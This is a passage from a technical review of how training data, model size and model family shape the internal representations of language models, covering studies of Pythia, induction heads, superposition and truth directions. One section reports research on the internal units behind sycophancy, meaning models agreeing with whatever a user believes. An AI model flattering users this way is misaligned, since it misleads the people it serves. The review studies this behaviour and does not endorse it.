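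If η is ordinary estimation error, it should shrink as a model sees more examples. To test this, the study compared language models with text-embedding models, which turn text into vectors for uses such as search. It grouped English words by frequency, 500 to a group, and measured how many of each word's ten nearest neighbours two models shared. Models shared more neighbours for common words, and the overlap fell roughly linearly with 1/√f, where f is the word's frequency. The error of a statistical average depends on sample size in the same way. The pattern held when the study used only words that every model treats as a single token, or only one part of speech. However, the frequencies describe English in general, not each model's own corpus, and the study did not change them experimentally.

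The same reasoning can apply to corpora. If a concept accounts for a fraction p of a corpus of N tokens, it appears about pN times, so the model's error on it should be roughly proportional to 1/√(pN). A corpus with one hundredth as many examples would then produce ten times the error. Large web corpora probably differ little in common words and much more in specialised material, so changing the corpus should matter most for rare concepts.

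The formula also shows how a difference in the amount of training data can look like an effect of model size. The largest DataDecide models train on about 250 times as many tokens as the smallest. Even if both draw on the same corpus and size has no effect, the small model's error would be about 16 times larger for every concept. Pythia avoids this problem because all its models train on the same number of tokens. The noisier model in any pair would limit their agreement, which may be why the study's regression linked similarity to both models having a lot of data. These calculations treat a model as if it estimates simple averages, so they are better for identifying which comparisons could be misleading than for predicting how large the effects will be.

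Huh and colleagues proposed a different explanation for convergence. They suggested that representations approach a table of how often things occur together. For two items x and y, the entry is log [P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))], which is positive when they appear together more often than chance would predict. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* objects that this table may differ between training datasets. It adds that vectors of a few thousand numbers can reproduce a table for billions of items only if the table has a much simpler structure than its size suggests, and that there is little evidence it does. If Huh and colleagues are right, two models should become more alike the more associations their corpora share. A researcher could test this by measuring that overlap before training any models and then checking whether it predicts their similarity.

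Models can also become more alike during training. In *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, Smith, Reddy and Schwab trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model and variants that differed only in their initial weights, data order or the subset of data used. The variants gave different probabilities for the next token, but the differences shrank as training continued. These measurements concern only outputs, although the title refers to mechanisms. The design is still good for studying provenance, because the variants with new initial weights provide a seed ceiling against which to judge the effect of changing the data.

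### Whether a change of data has the same effect at different sizes

If small and large models learn much the same things from a corpus, replacing that corpus should affect them in similar ways. To test this, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten training distributions, giving the larger models proportionally more text. Six distributions came from single sources such as Wikipedia, and four came from automatic methods that select text suited to a particular task. The researchers then computed each model's loss, a measure of prediction error, on six test sets.

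For each test set, the question was whether the distributions that gave a small model a low loss also gave the largest model a low loss. They generally did. The losses of the 57-million-parameter model correlated highly with those of the 760-million one, although training it took 175 times less computation. The 40-million model needed 370 times less. Its losses still correlated highly on four test sets but less well on SQuAD, which asks questions about short passages, and on TriviaQA, which asks trivia questions. (The largest model has only 19 times as many parameters as the smallest, but it also trains on more text, so the gap in computation is much wider.)

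A small model could be informative even on a task it could not do. On HellaSwag and COPA, two multiple-choice tests of common sense, some small models did no better than guessing, but their losses still rose and fell with those of the large model. Loss can reflect a slight increase in the probability of the right answer before the model starts choosing it. The losses also moved together on most individual HellaSwag questions, but the agreement was weaker on individual SQuAD questions.

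A high correlation of this kind is less informative than it sounds. Corpora as distinct as Wikipedia and general web text can differ so much in their effects that models of any size will rank them the same way. Ranking two similar web corpora is harder. Across all pairs of corpora, the DataDecide models chose wrongly about one time in five. Correlation also does not measure the size of an effect, so it could be high even if a new corpus improved the large model twice as much as the small one. Similar improvements in loss can also have different internal causes. A small model might learn common phrases from a corpus while a large one learns the rule that generates them.

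Khaddaj and colleagues also used image classifiers to estimate how much each training image raised or lowered the loss on a given test image. They then used these estimates to predict the loss of their largest network after training on random subsets of the data. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the rank correlation between predicted and actual loss was 0.21 when the estimates came from the largest network itself and 0.19 when they came from a network 1,000 times smaller. The small network's estimates therefore predicted the loss almost as well as the large network's, but both left most of the variation unexplained. Better estimation methods might reveal differences between the sizes that these methods miss.

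In a practical test, Khaddaj and colleagues used language models with 125 million to 760 million parameters to select training text for a 760-million-parameter model, aiming to improve its results on SQuAD and on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Text selected with a proxy of any size was much better than random text. But the benefit began to decline once the proxy's training used a quarter as much computation as the large model's, whereas losses still correlated highly at a 175-fold gap. Choosing the best text for one task probably requires finer distinctions than ranking ten broad distributions.

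This study's design may be its most useful feature for the question about internal structure. It crosses several corpora with several model sizes, as the four-model experiment requires, but it compares only losses.

### How training settings affect the comparison

A corpus can look better or worse depending on how the researcher trains the model. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, a study of more than 20,000 training runs. They compared 23 data recipes, which differed in their sources, filtering or removal of duplicates, using models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters, was the most important setting.

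In one example, researchers trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM, a filtered web corpus, and on a version of it with stricter removal of repeated text. The original version gave better results at one commonly used learning rate, and the stricter version gave better results at a slightly higher one. Someone who tested only one of these rates would have reached the opposite conclusion from someone who tested only the other.

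A simplified calculation for a single training step shows how this can happen. Let η now stand for the learning rate. The improvement in loss on the test text is approximately

ηa − ½η²c.

Here a measures how well the training data pushes the parameters in the direction that helps on the test text. The second term is the penalty for taking too large a step, and c depends on how sharply the loss curves in the direction of the step. Suppose corpus A has a = 1.0 and c = 20, and corpus B has a = 0.9 and c = 10. At a learning rate of 0.01, A gives the larger improvement, 0.0090 against 0.0085. At 0.03, B gives the larger improvement, 0.0225 against 0.0210. The ranking of the same two corpora reverses at a learning rate of 0.02.

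Wang and colleagues' proposed remedy is to train the small models with a very low learning rate, typically between 0.00001 and 0.000001, so that the second term hardly matters. Usual rates for their small models are 0.0003 or 0.001. They compared how the small models ranked the recipes with how larger models ranked them, after tuning the larger models' settings separately for each recipe, as developers do in practice. At the usual rates, the rank correlation was below 0.75. With much lower rates, it rose above 0.92 for all three small architectures they tried.

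This complicates the evidence from DataDecide, which keeps the training settings the same across corpora. Wang and colleagues warn that conclusions from such a suite may depend on the settings chosen. The four-model experiment could have the same problem. If one learning rate suits corpus A better than corpus B, a difference in the models' internals may reflect how well each model was trained rather than what its text contained. The experimenter could reduce this risk by tuning the settings for each corpus and model size, or by checking that the similarity scores are stable across several reasonable settings.

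Training a small model at a very low learning rate may make it more useful for judging data quality but less useful for studying internal structure. Wang and colleagues prove their result for random-feature models, whose internal features are random and fixed, so that training changes only the weights that combine them into an output. Researchers can use such a model to rank corpora even though it learns no features. A transformer trained at a very low rate does change internally, but perhaps too little to form the circuits researchers hope to study. Wang and colleagues tested predictions and benchmark scores, so it remains unknown whether these small models also resemble large ones internally.

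### From training text to a circuit

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) comes closest to linking data, internal structure and size. The paper studies how particular pieces of training text affect induction heads, which do the copying in the induction circuit. It uses the four smallest Pythia models, with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters.

Their method estimates how training on a text z would change a chosen head. It starts with a score f for how well the head does its job, and calculates

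influence(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f.

∇L(z) describes how the loss on text z changes as the head's parameters change. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. ∇f describes which parameter changes would raise the head's score. H measures how sharply the loss curves in different directions, and its inverse H⁻¹ adjusts the expected step for that curvature. A high value means that training on z should push the head towards working as an induction head. The calculation covers only the head's own parameters, so it leaves out text that helps by improving another component the head relies on.

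Because these values are estimates, Chen and colleagues tested them by retraining the models through the period when induction heads form, using the same random seed and data order. Removing the most influential texts, at most 10 per cent of the total, delayed or weakened the heads, and adding extra copies made them form sooner. Removing or adding random texts had little effect. The influential texts were often highly repetitive and included XML, LaTeX, code, database entries and meaningless strings. The models' ability to use earlier text to predict later text changed along with the heads.

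However, the models eventually reached similar induction scores with or without these texts. The heads continued to develop even when Chen and colleagues blocked learning from 95 per cent of the samples during part of this period. The data therefore affected how soon the circuit formed but had little effect on its final strength. Two corpora with different amounts of code might likewise produce the same heads at different times, so a researcher who compared the models early in training could mistake a delay for a lasting difference. This may not apply to every circuit. Nearly any corpus contains repetition, which promotes induction heads, but a circuit for chess notation might never form in a model that had seen no chess.

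To test whether the same kind of text works at different model sizes, Chen and colleagues took the 2,000 most influential samples for the 14-million-parameter model. They had a large language model describe the patterns in these samples and write programs that generated new text with the same patterns. They added this synthetic text to the training data of all four models. For the 160-million-parameter model, they also tried synthetic text based on the samples most influential for that model. The induction scores at the end of the training period were as follows.

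| Model trained | Model used to find the patterns | Score without added text | Score with added text | Change |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 14M | 14M | 0.432 | 0.485 | +12.3% |
| 31M | 14M | 0.472 | 0.523 | +10.8% |
| 70M | 14M | 0.304 | 0.352 | +15.8% |
| 160M | 14M | 0.508 | 0.558 | +9.8% |
| 160M | 160M | 0.508 | 0.521 | +2.6% |

Patterns found with the smallest model sped up the formation of induction heads at every model size. In the 160-million-parameter model, they worked better than patterns found with that model. Chen and colleagues conclude that the kind of text needed to form these heads does not depend on model size.

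The consistent gains support this, but the last row is harder to explain. If both sizes needed the same patterns, and the method identified them equally well in each, the two kinds of synthetic text should have worked about equally well in the 160-million model. Perhaps influence is easier to estimate in a smaller model, or the programs for the 14-million version happened to produce better text. In the 14-million model, synthetic text worked better than natural influential text up to about 50,000 added samples, but worse at 100,000, probably because the synthetic samples had become too repetitive.

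The experiment also covers a narrow range of models. The largest has only about eleven times as many parameters as the smallest, and all four were trained on the Pile, so the results do not show whether the same text would help in a model trained on a different corpus. Chen and colleagues did calculate influence values for OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but retraining those models would have cost too much, so they could not check whether the texts they identified affect the heads. A cheaper next step would be to add the same synthetic text to the training data of small and larger models trained on two different corpora. This would test data and model size together, at least for this one circuit.

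## What size changes when the training data stay the same

Most of the experiments so far changed the training data and looked for changes inside the model. Another way to test the strong claim about provenance is to keep the data fixed and change the model's size. If shared data were enough, a small and a large model trained on one corpus would match about as closely as two models of equal size that differ only in random seed. The Pythia models suit this test because they all trained on the same text in the same order. They differ in several ways, but it is harder to say how much of the difference comes from size itself.

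### Late layers in small models

Diehl Martinez and colleagues found that layers settle sooner in larger Pythia models. They used CKA to compare each layer's updates during training with its updates at the end. A fifth of the way through training, the average score in the 2.8-billion-parameter model was about 0.8 for MLP updates and 0.7 for attention updates, compared with around 0.5 in the 70- and 160-million-parameter models. Early layers settled first at every size, and the larger models were ahead mainly because their later layers also settled sooner. The study compared each model only with its own final state, so small and large models could still have ended up with the same structure.

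*Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* bears more directly on where they end up. In this 2026 paper, Xu introduced a measure called Subspace PGA. A model's unembedding matrix turns its final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The matrix amplifies some directions of that vector far more than others, and Xu took the most amplified ones as the readout subspace. Subspace PGA tests whether the distances between inputs at a given layer align better with this subspace than with random subspaces of the same size.

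The result is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the readout subspace's score exceeds the random average. If 100 random subspaces scored 0.40 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the readout subspace scored 0.60, z would be 10. A negative z means that the layer's distances align less well with the readout subspace than with random subspaces on average. Random subspaces of a wide space tend to have very similar scores, so even a modest difference can produce a large z. The sign of z is therefore easier to compare across models than its size.

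Xu applied the measure to seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to three models from other families. In every model, some intermediate layers aligned with the readout, with a peak z between 9 and 24. The Pythia models were all trained on identical text, but those with vectors of 1,024 numbers or fewer, the largest of which has 410 million parameters, gradually lost this alignment in their late layers during training, even while their predictions kept improving. Those with vectors of 2,048 numbers or more kept the alignment throughout.

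Depth probably does not explain the split, since the 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers and the 1-billion-parameter model has 16. The amount of training relative to size might explain it. The 410-million model finished training at about 730 tokens per parameter and the 1-billion model at 300. Perhaps the larger model would also lose the alignment if it trained long enough. Pythia's published snapshots allow a partial check, because the smaller model reached 300 tokens per parameter after about 123 billion tokens. If its late layers were still aligned then, the length of training would be a plausible cause.

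Xu describes the change as "masking rather than destroying" the predictive structure. A few dominant directions moved away from the readout. As in the earlier CKA example, directions with very large variation can outweigh the rest in a distance-based measure. The unembedding can still use the smaller directions, so predictions need not get worse. When Xu removed the dominant directions, the alignment returned. A researcher comparing small and large models by distance could therefore report a mismatch even though a probe would recover the same information from both.

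In November 2026 Xu replaced the paper with a revision, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026), which omits Subspace PGA and the claim about size. The omission does not show that the earlier measurements were wrong, but the new experiments change how one might interpret them. Xu took the 5 per cent of directions that the unembedding amplifies least and replaced the final vector's component along them with its average. This moved the logits less than equally long changes in random directions did, but changed the predicted probabilities several times as much on average.

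A prediction usually depends on a few plausible tokens. If "cup" and "glass" are the leading candidates, raising both scores equally does not affect the choice between them, but a small change in the difference between the scores can reverse it. Xu found that the least amplified directions carry a large share of such differences in all ten models tested, including the same seven Pythia sizes, so this property of the geometry holds at both small and large sizes. It also suggests a limit of Subspace PGA, which is built on the most amplified directions and so might show a loss of alignment in a layer that still separates the leading candidates well.

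### How much of this is peculiar to Pythia

Some apparent effects of size could also come from Pythia's architecture and training settings. The smallest Pythia models get worse at prediction towards the end of training, a problem called saturation. Earlier researchers linked saturation to a low effective rank in the unembedding, where the matrix concentrates on relatively few directions. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) tested this link by training 108 models on the Pile, built in the style of OLMo, another open model family.

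Kulkarni and colleagues trained a model that matched the 14-million-parameter Pythia model except that its attention and MLP steps ran one after the other instead of in parallel. The Pythia model's predictions deteriorated late in training, which is known as saturation, and its effective rank dropped sharply. The matched model showed neither change. When they trained it on fewer tokens with a smaller batch size, its effective rank fell, but its predictions still did not deteriorate. Small size and a low effective rank are therefore not enough to cause saturation.

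Effective rank also depended on other training settings. Larger batches consistently raised it, and weaker weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, lowered it. Among models of 28 million parameters with nearly the same prediction error, effective rank varied by a factor of two, so even models that share corpus and size can differ in geometry. Kulkarni and colleagues recommend comparing such measures only between models with matched training settings.

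Their results do not overturn Xu's, because they mostly concern the unembedding matrix, while Subspace PGA concerns the vectors that a model computes for its inputs. The effective rank of the final-layer vectors varied little between their training settings. But their results make Pythia alone a weak basis for inferring a general threshold between widths of 1,024 and 2,048. Applying Subspace PGA to small models from other suites would show whether the late-layer change is common.

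The effect of size also varies from layer to layer. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measured how closely the distances between a prompt's tokens resemble distances along the branches of a tree. Size alone predicted this resemblance only weakly, and its effect could reverse from one kind of text to another. Most of the visible difference between sizes arose in the first few layers and near the end, while the middle layers levelled off at similar values. The comparison used released models and did not hold the training data constant, so it can't isolate the effect of size. Still, it is a reason to compare sizes layer by layer rather than only at the final layer.

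### What a small model leaves out

Size can matter even when the text is the same because a corpus contains more patterns than a small model can represent well. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose a corpus contains 100,000 features, and the frequency of each is proportional to 1/rank, so the tenth most common appears a tenth as often as the first. (Word frequencies in natural language roughly follow this pattern, known as Zipf's law.) Suppose also that a small model represents the 1,000 most common features perfectly and none of the others. The share of all feature occurrences that it covers is

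(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100,000) ≈ 7.49 / 12.09 ≈ 0.62.

The small model represents 1 per cent of the features but covers about 62 per cent of feature occurrences. A larger model that represents the 10,000 most common features covers about 81 per cent. The small model has only a tenth of the larger model's features, but these account for 76 per cent of the occurrences that the larger model covers. A similarity score averaged over ordinary text could therefore be high for this pair even though the small model lacks most of the larger model's features.

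A feature at rank 5,000 is in the larger model but not in the smaller one. Suppose someone adds text that makes this feature ten times more common and leaves the other frequencies unchanged. It becomes as common as the feature at rank 500, so the small model represents it too, in place of the feature previously at rank 1,000. Size therefore determines whether a model has the feature when the training data are the original corpus, but not when they are the enriched one. Data and size interact in this example, and neither accounts for a fixed percentage of the outcome. A feature that matters for safety might be detectable only in larger models until the corpus changed.

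Real networks probably do not have such a sharp cutoff, because superposition lets them store more features than they have dimensions. These features interfere with each other, since an active feature also registers faintly along the directions of others that overlap with it. The squared overlap between two random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m, so a typical overlap is about 0.044 at Pythia's smallest width of 512 and 0.014 at its largest width of 5,120. A wider model can therefore store the same features with less interference, or more features with the same interference.

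*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) compared two regimes in a simplified network. In weak superposition, the network represents the more common features and mostly leaves out the rest, as in the example above. Its loss is roughly the total frequency of the features it leaves out. In strong superposition, the network represents many more features, but they interfere with each other. Its loss falls close to a power law as width grows, whatever the feature frequencies. The regime makes a considerable difference to what carries over between small and large models. A probe for a rare feature fails in a small model with weak superposition because the feature is absent, while in strong superposition the feature may be present but too noisy for the probe to read reliably.

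*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns against inferring a real language model's regime from how its loss changes with size. In strong superposition with evenly spread directions, the simplified network's loss falls as 1/m, but the exponent changes when feature frequencies drop steeply enough with rank. Measurements of a language model's final token-scoring matrix can support an interpretation of that matrix, but they do not identify what drives the loss elsewhere in the network. A stronger test would be to change the width or the feature frequencies and check whether interference predicts the resulting change in loss.

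A model may also treat common and rare features differently. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) studied Rosetta neurons, which respond to the same inputs as neurons in other models. Their number grew with model size, but more slowly than the total number of neurons. To explain this, the paper proposes that a network represents its most important features relatively cleanly in single neurons, up to a cutoff that depends on its size, and leaves the rest in superposition. Importance here includes both how often a feature occurs and how useful it is for prediction. If this is right, a larger model might represent a feature in one neuron while a smaller model spreads it over many. A researcher who looked only at single neurons could then wrongly conclude that the smaller model lacks the feature.

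Frequency also affects when a model learns a feature. In the example, the feature at rank 5,000 occurs a fifth as often as the one at rank 1,000, so the model needs five times as much text to see it the same number of times. Several theories of how performance depends on scale therefore assume that models learn frequent or otherwise important patterns first. A large model early in training could then lack the same rare features as a small model that has finished training. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) points out that too few observations, an overly restricted representation, or incomplete optimisation can produce similar learning curves. A missing feature alone doesn't show which of these is responsible. More text would help with the first, a larger model with the second, and longer or better-tuned training with the third.

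### Finer structure with more training

Researchers can study the effect of additional training more precisely when they know in advance what a model should represent. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, generated sequences of the letters A, B and C from a process with three hidden states. At each step, the process emits a letter and may change state. The best way to predict the next letter is to work out how probable each hidden state is, given the letters so far. These three probabilities add up to 1, so they define a point in a triangle, called a simplex. The points for many different sequences form a fractal.

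Farrugia-Roberts trained 16 small transformers with different random seeds for 10 million steps and used a linear probe to recover the three probabilities from each model's final layer. The probe's error and the model's prediction error above the lowest achievable level both fell roughly as a power law, so each doubling of training steps reduced each error by a roughly constant fraction. The recovered pattern also became visibly sharper with training. This correlation does not establish that the improvement in representation caused the improvement in prediction, or the reverse.

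When Farrugia-Roberts trained one model for 100 million steps, the probe error eventually stopped falling and started to rise, then apparently levelled off. The paper offers a simple explanation. Suppose the ideal representation is at 0 on a line, but a model of this size can only settle at −0.1. If the model starts at 1 and moves steadily towards −0.1, its squared error falls from 1 to 0 as it passes the ideal point, then rises to 0.01. This explanation matches the overall shape of the curve, but a simple version fitted to the measurements did not match them in detail.

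A finite transformer cannot represent the exact probabilities in this task, so its size may limit how precise it can become with more data. The experiment did not test this directly, because every model had about 142,000 parameters. Each training step also used newly generated sequences, so training for longer also meant training on more data. Repeating the experiment with several network sizes would cleanly test whether larger models settle closer to the exact probabilities, since the process that generates the data would stay the same.

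### Wide and narrow networks on the same data

Earlier research on image classifiers found that internal structure can depend on a network's capacity relative to the amount of training data, and not on size alone. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained networks of different widths and depths on the same images and used CKA to compare their layers. Very wide or deep networks contained a long run of consecutive layers with almost the same representation, which they called block structure. When they trained the same architectures on less data, block structure appeared in narrower networks too.

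The Pythia models all share one corpus, so the larger ones also have much more capacity relative to their data. Block structure may not appear in them, because Nguyen and colleagues trained their networks for hundreds of passes over small image collections. But their experiment shows that a fixed training set can put small and large networks in different regimes.

Outside the block structure, networks of different widths and depths had similar representations at the same relative depth. Inside it, representations were unique to each network, even when two networks differed only in random seed. One direction explained most of the variation in the block's layers, and removing it almost eliminated the block structure. In Xu's later results on language models, a few dominant directions also controlled the distances. However, the late-layer change occurred in small models, while block structure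 is typical of networks with a lot of capacity for their data.

Deep and wide networks can also learn somewhat different things from the same images, even when they are equally accurate. Nguyen and colleagues compared 100 deep networks with 100 wide ones whose average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was statistically indistinguishable. The two groups' errors differed by considerably more than chance would produce.

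Some differences between narrow and wide networks come from the training setup, and researchers can remove them by changing it. Under the standard setup, a learning rate that suits a narrow network makes activations and gradients grow out of control in a very wide one. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) explains that lowering the rate in proportion to width prevents this but leaves the network's internal features close to their random starting point. Maximal update parameterization (μP) instead adjusts the starting weights and learning rates layer by layer, so that the network keeps learning features as width increases. The paper extends μP to Gated Delta Networks, a newer architecture.

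Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, used μP to train image networks and transformers at many widths. Networks that were wide enough had nearly the same losses and made nearly the same predictions on individual test items. Their internal kernels also converged, as did the transformers' attention patterns. This is good evidence that internal structure can stay similar across sizes when the data and training time are fixed and the setup is suitable.

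The width needed for agreement depended on the task. On CIFAR-5m, a large collection of small images, a width of 128 was nearly enough for a full pass through the data. One pass through Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, required a width of around 4,000. Only the two largest Pythia models are about that wide or wider. On language and on the harder image task, narrow networks matched wide ones early in training and then fell behind, so longer training required greater width for agreement. The Pythia models were trained on 300 billion tokens, far more than one pass through Wikitext-103, so the smaller ones may be well outside the range where agreement lasts.

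Vyas and colleagues identified two sources of the later differences. One is random variation from the starting weights, which shrinks as networks get wider. Averaging the outputs of several networks can also remove it. The other is a systematic disadvantage of narrow networks, which did worse than a single wide network even when the outputs of many were averaged. Repeating the data also weakened the agreement. When image networks trained many times on a small set, differences in training error remained even at the largest widths.

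A follow-up, *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024), varied how strongly networks learn new features and found that training curves at different widths were closer together when feature learning was stronger. Both studies mainly concern width, whereas model families such as Pythia also change depth and other settings. Using μP in the four-model experiment would make it easier to attribute a difference between small and large models to size. Training the models for several lengths of time would also help, because Vyas and colleagues established agreement only at a fixed training time.

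### What a shared corpus fixes

Two models trained on the same corpus are exposed to the same patterns at the same frequencies, so both will probably learn the common ones if they train for long enough with suitable settings. But the shared corpus does not determine how many rarer patterns each model represents, how much those patterns interfere with one another, or which directions contribute most to the distances between its representations. The strong claim about provenance is therefore too strong in its "when" part as well as its "only when" part.

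Models of different sizes can be similar even when they don't share a training corpus. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) found common structure in the predictions of several model families and linked it to the statistics of language. Much of what small and large Pythia models share might therefore also appear in models trained on other text. Size still made a difference within Pythia, where continuations sampled from larger models were closer to those that people wrote.

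Researchers could test the account based on frequency and capacity without measuring every feature. They would choose features that range from common to rare in the corpus and look for each one in a small and a large model. If the account is right, agreement between the models should be high for the most common features and fall around the point where the small model's representations become unreliable. Retraining the small model on a corpus with more examples of some features just beyond that point should make those features easier to find. If they remained absent, frequency would not be the main obstacle, and the small model might lack the depth or the circuits needed to compute them.

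## Families of released models and the problem of shared ancestry

Several studies of released models have found that models in the same family are more alike internally than models from different families. Shared training data is only one possible reason, because part of the resemblance exists before training and some small models are derived from larger ones.

### How much more alike family members are

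Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, compared how models represent 20 emotions and a neutral state. Jeong gave each model short passages describing people in each state, averaged the last-token vectors for each state, and subtracted the overall average. Jeong then used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare the arrangement of the 21 resulting vectors across models.

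The main comparison covers five instruct models (models fine-tuned to follow instructions) with 1.5 to 8 billion (B) parameters. The correlation averaged 0.834 across the ten pairs and was highest, at 0.919, between Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, the only pair from the same family. The base versions of these two models, from before the fine-tuning, had a correlation of 0.910. The correlation between the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B was 0.918, so the two Llama sizes differed about as little as one model before and after fine-tuning.

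Without the Llama pair, the average is about 0.82, so the family advantage is roughly 0.09. This estimate comes from a single pair, which would rank first among ten by chance one time in ten. A shared family also did not guarantee a high score. Jeong tested Gemma 3 1B as well, and its base version scored only 0.19 against its own instruct version. The base model's vectors for unrelated sentences point in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.997, and Jeong considers the distances between them too noisy to interpret.

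*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) provides a larger set of model pairs, drawn from 14 models in six families, all with about 3 billion parameters or fewer. Each model read paired sentences such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." Vicidomini subtracted one sentence's vector from the other's at the final full stop, where both sentences have the same token, and found the direction that dominates these differences. Repeating this for 33 kinds of fact, such as a person's mother tongue or a country's official language, gave each model 33 truth directions. Vicidomini then tabulated the angles between each model's directions and correlated the tables of different models, using only kinds of fact that both models knew reasonably well.

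Noise in the tables lowers a correlation like this. To measure the noise, Vicidomini rebuilt each model's table from four samples of sentences and used the agreement between the versions as the model's reliability. The corrected agreement between two models is their observed agreement divided by the geometric mean of their reliabilities. This corrects only for noise from the choice of sentences. It does not provide a seed ceiling, because Vicidomini did not have a second training run of any model.

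The corrected agreement averaged 0.861 over 15 pairs within families and 0.786 over 76 pairs across families. The difference, calculated from the unrounded averages, is 0.076 with a standard error of 0.020, but the 91 pairs come from only 14 models, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Ten of the 15 within-family pairs are between Qwen 2.5 models, and three of the five Qwen models are versions of the same 3-billion-parameter model. These three also have the highest average agreement with all the models in the set, so the within-family average may be high partly because Qwen models tend to agree more with other models in general.

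Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, studied a much wider range of sizes, from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They examined sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever a user believes, in 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. In each model, they used a classifier to pick out 42 to 101 MLP units whose activity distinguished sycophantic answers from others. They then summarised the activity of these units in a few directions and used CCA to match the directions between models. The average correlation was 0.627 within families and 0.480 across them, compared with 0.222 for randomly chosen units.

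The within-family figure includes pairs that differ only in fine-tuning. Based on the published list of models, ten of the 60 family pairs match a base model with its own instruct version, and those ten average 0.754. Without them, the average for family members of different sizes is about 0.60, and the within-family advantage falls from about 0.15 to about 0.12.

The advantage nearly disappeared when Wang and colleagues measured what each unit contributed to its layer's output and not simply how active it was. If a unit adds the vector u to a total MLP update m, its contribution is essentially

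(u · m) / ‖m‖².

This measure is positive when the unit pushes in the direction of the whole update and negative when it pushes against it. Agreement was 0.677 within families and 0.639 across them, and the within-family figure falls to about 0.65 when the base–instruct pairs are left out. Much of the family resemblance in this behaviour therefore seems to be in how strongly units respond, while their roles are shared more widely.

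An informal test by a newcomer to interpretability found a far larger family advantage, using debiased CKA on 10,000 texts from the Pile. Llama 3.2 1B and 3B had an average score of 0.605 over 81 pairings of layers, while four pairs of models from different families averaged between 0.05 and 0.11. These averages include pairings of early layers with late ones, which lowers all of them. The Llama models were the only within-family pair tested, and they were most alike at the first layer, where the score of 0.914 probably reflects their shared tokenizer and similar token vectors. The test also included Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters but did not compare them with each other. That comparison would have been more informative about training data, because the two models share a corpus and neither derives from the other.

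Family resemblance also appears in what models write. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which model had written a text. It was right 96.3 per cent of the time for four instruct models from different families, but only 59.8 per cent of the time for four sizes of Qwen 2.5. Guessing would give 25 per cent in both cases. However, it could tell the base and instruct versions of Qwen 2.5 7B apart 96.8 per cent of the time. Base and instruct versions are usually the most similar pairs internally, so how similarly two models write is a poor guide to how similar they are internally.

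### Similarity before any training

Models in the same family share some similarities even before training. Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, compared early language models such as BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet. Using CKA, they found that models with the same design but different depths, such as the 12-layer and 24-layer BERT, had similar representations, and noted that shared training data might be the reason.

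Training every design on one corpus would have been too expensive, so Wu and colleagues compared untrained models, whose weights are random. GPT-2 models were more similar to each other than to XLNet models, and XLNet models were also more similar to each other than to GPT-2 models. Neither training data nor the training process can explain this similarity within families, so it must come from the design, including how each family splits text into tokens.

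A simplified calculation shows how random weights can produce similar geometry. Suppose an untrained model gives every token a random vector of length one and represents a sentence by the average of its token vectors. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random vectors are almost perpendicular, so the dot product of two sentence vectors depends almost entirely on the tokens they share. Take two sentences of ten different tokens each, with four tokens in common. Their dot product is about 4/100, and each sentence's dot product with itself is about 10/100, so the cosine between them is about 0.4. A second model with the same tokenizer but different random vectors gives nearly the same value, so the two models place the same sentences close together. A different tokenizer changes which tokens the sentences share, and so changes the geometry. Later layers make the calculation more complicated,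 but their effect also depends on the architecture.

Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026), in *To Align or Not To Align*, measured this starting similarity in more recent models. While developing a score to predict which pairs of models will combine well, they compared untrained models by the overlap between their ten nearest neighbours. Among nine families of language models, the overlap was between 0.4 and 0.8 within a family and about 0.35 across families. Over 42 pairs of text models, the overlap before training correlated at 0.91 with the overlap after training.

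Gröger and colleagues found an overlap of only 0.2 to 0.4 between trained and untrained models, so training changed the neighbourhoods a great deal. The correlation therefore does not mean that trained models keep their initial geometry. The architecture and tokenizer may instead influence both the starting geometry and what the model learns. Families with similar designs may also tend to have similar training data. Nine families form only 36 pairs of different families, so the 42 pairs probably include some comparisons within a family. Models from the same family would be alike both before and after training, which by itself would raise the correlation.

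Initial similarity is a weaker explanation for some of the more specific findings. At an early layer, Vicidomini's tables of truth directions agreed between models by only 0.03 on average, although the sentences were the same. The agreement arose in later layers, so it cannot come only from the words in the sentences or the vectors assigned to them. Comparing untrained models at those later layers would settle whether learning produced the agreement. The same control would help with Jeong's emotion passages, where two models might agree partly because passages about related emotions share many words.

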